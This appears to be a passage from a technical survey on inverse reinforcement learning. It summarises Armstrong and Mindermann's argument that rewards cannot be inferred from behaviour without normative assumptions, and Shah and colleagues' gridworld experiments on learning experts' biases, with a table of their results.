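1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. So the policy is $\pi=p(R)$.
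2. At best, an observer learns the whole policy and the environment. Further observation of the person then adds nothing.
3. Every reward fits the policy, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$.
4. Suppose the observer prefers simple explanations, where the complexity of a pair $(p,R)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any pair that fits gives the policy as soon as one applies $p$ to $R$, which takes only a short instruction. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
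5. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. One combines the planner that always produces $\pi$ with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The third reverses both parts of the second.
6. For any pair that fits, the pair $(-p,-R)$ fits too, where $-p$ does what $p$ would do with the opposite reward. Adding the two minus signs takes almost no extra code.
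7. The explanation that people would accept as reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it contains information that isn't in the policy.

If all this is right, choosing the simplest explanation means choosing an absurd one over the reasonable one. The speeding driver could be a sensible person who fears fines, a machine-like driver with no preferences, or someone who longs to speed past the police and always does the opposite of what they want. Choosing the wrong explanation can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an agent does on the person's behalf, there is some reward that fits the person's behaviour and under which the agent's loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

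Step 4 depends on the programming language. One can design a language in which the true pair has the code "0" and everything else has an extremely long code. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express the operations in steps 4 to 6 briefly, but they don't define a reasonable language independently. Their argument also allows differences in length up to a constant that depends on the language.

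Step 7 is a conjecture, supported by the facts that biases are intricate (people's susceptibility to irrelevant numbers differs between chocolate and wine, for instance), that cultures and individuals disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating preferences from errors. Even if step 7 is wrong and a good theory of human psychology turns out to be short, the absurd pairs would still be about as simple as any other, and the reversed reward in step 6 doesn't depend on the conjecture.

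Another possible reply is that many biases are sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited computing power, or would have been in the environment where humans evolved. That could provide a principled planner. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that deriving such a planner seems extremely difficult in practice, and that the approach assumes people's goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they consider false.

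Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how reasonably they act. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. Their result doesn't rule out IRL that makes such assumptions, and all the feature-building methods make one by fixing the planner in advance. FIRL then favours small trees and BNP-FIRL favours few conjunctions, but these preferences only affect which reward is chosen, so they can't reveal that the planner is wrong.

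### Learning the expert's biases

Shah and colleagues tested two such assumptions. They represented the planner by a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. After training the planner, they could hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the output matched the expert's behaviour.

Both methods assume the expert plans the same way across similar tasks. The first also assumes the expert's reward is known for some tasks, and learns the planner from those tasks. The second assumes the expert is close to optimal. It trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrations.

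The experts were simulated agents on 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. An overconfident agent overestimated the probability of each move's most likely outcome, a myopic one planned only a few steps ahead, and a naive one gave in to nearby temptations. Each also had a noisy version. The learners received 8,000 demonstrated policies, and the first method also received the rewards behind 7,000 of them.

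The table shows the percentage of the best possible return that an optimal planner earned with the inferred reward. The first two result columns use the same kind of network, trained in advance to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann agent. The last column uses an exact planning calculation instead of the network and does not account for bias.

| Expert | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned from known rewards | Learned from near-optimal start | Exact planner |
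|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Noisy, no bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming either standard model. But the exact planner beat both learned planners on all six noiseless experts, including the five biased ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least with the planners of 2019, a neural planner's inaccuracy reduces performance more than learning the bias improves it. Judging from the table, ignoring noise also did far more damage in these tests than ignoring bias. Ignoring bias did little harm in this task because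 an agent that knows where the best square is can go there and stay, so a wrongly inferred penalty elsewhere on the grid would hardly affect the score.

When the researchers dropped the near-optimal start and trained the planner and rewards together from scratch, the score fell to 2.6% for all twelve experts. Because the score was the same for each expert, the inferred rewards apparently had little to do with the demonstrations. Yet this version predicted the experts' moves on grids with new walls better than the version with the near-optimal start, for example 72% against 64% for the optimal expert. This largely fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a planner and a reward can together predict behaviour well even when the reward alone is worthless.

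All the experts were simulated, and every square had its own reward, so the experiments don't show what a learner that constructs features would do with biased demonstrations. Shah and colleagues also consider it a strong assumption that a person has the same biases in different tasks.

A known bias can even make rewards easier to infer. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, or *Human irrationality* (2021) for short, describes a person near a hole with two rewards within reach, whose sizes the observer doesn't know. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer doesn't learn which one that is. An optimistic person risks the fall and heads for the larger reward, so the observer does. An observer who assumed this person was rational would instead conclude that they don't much mind falling into the hole.
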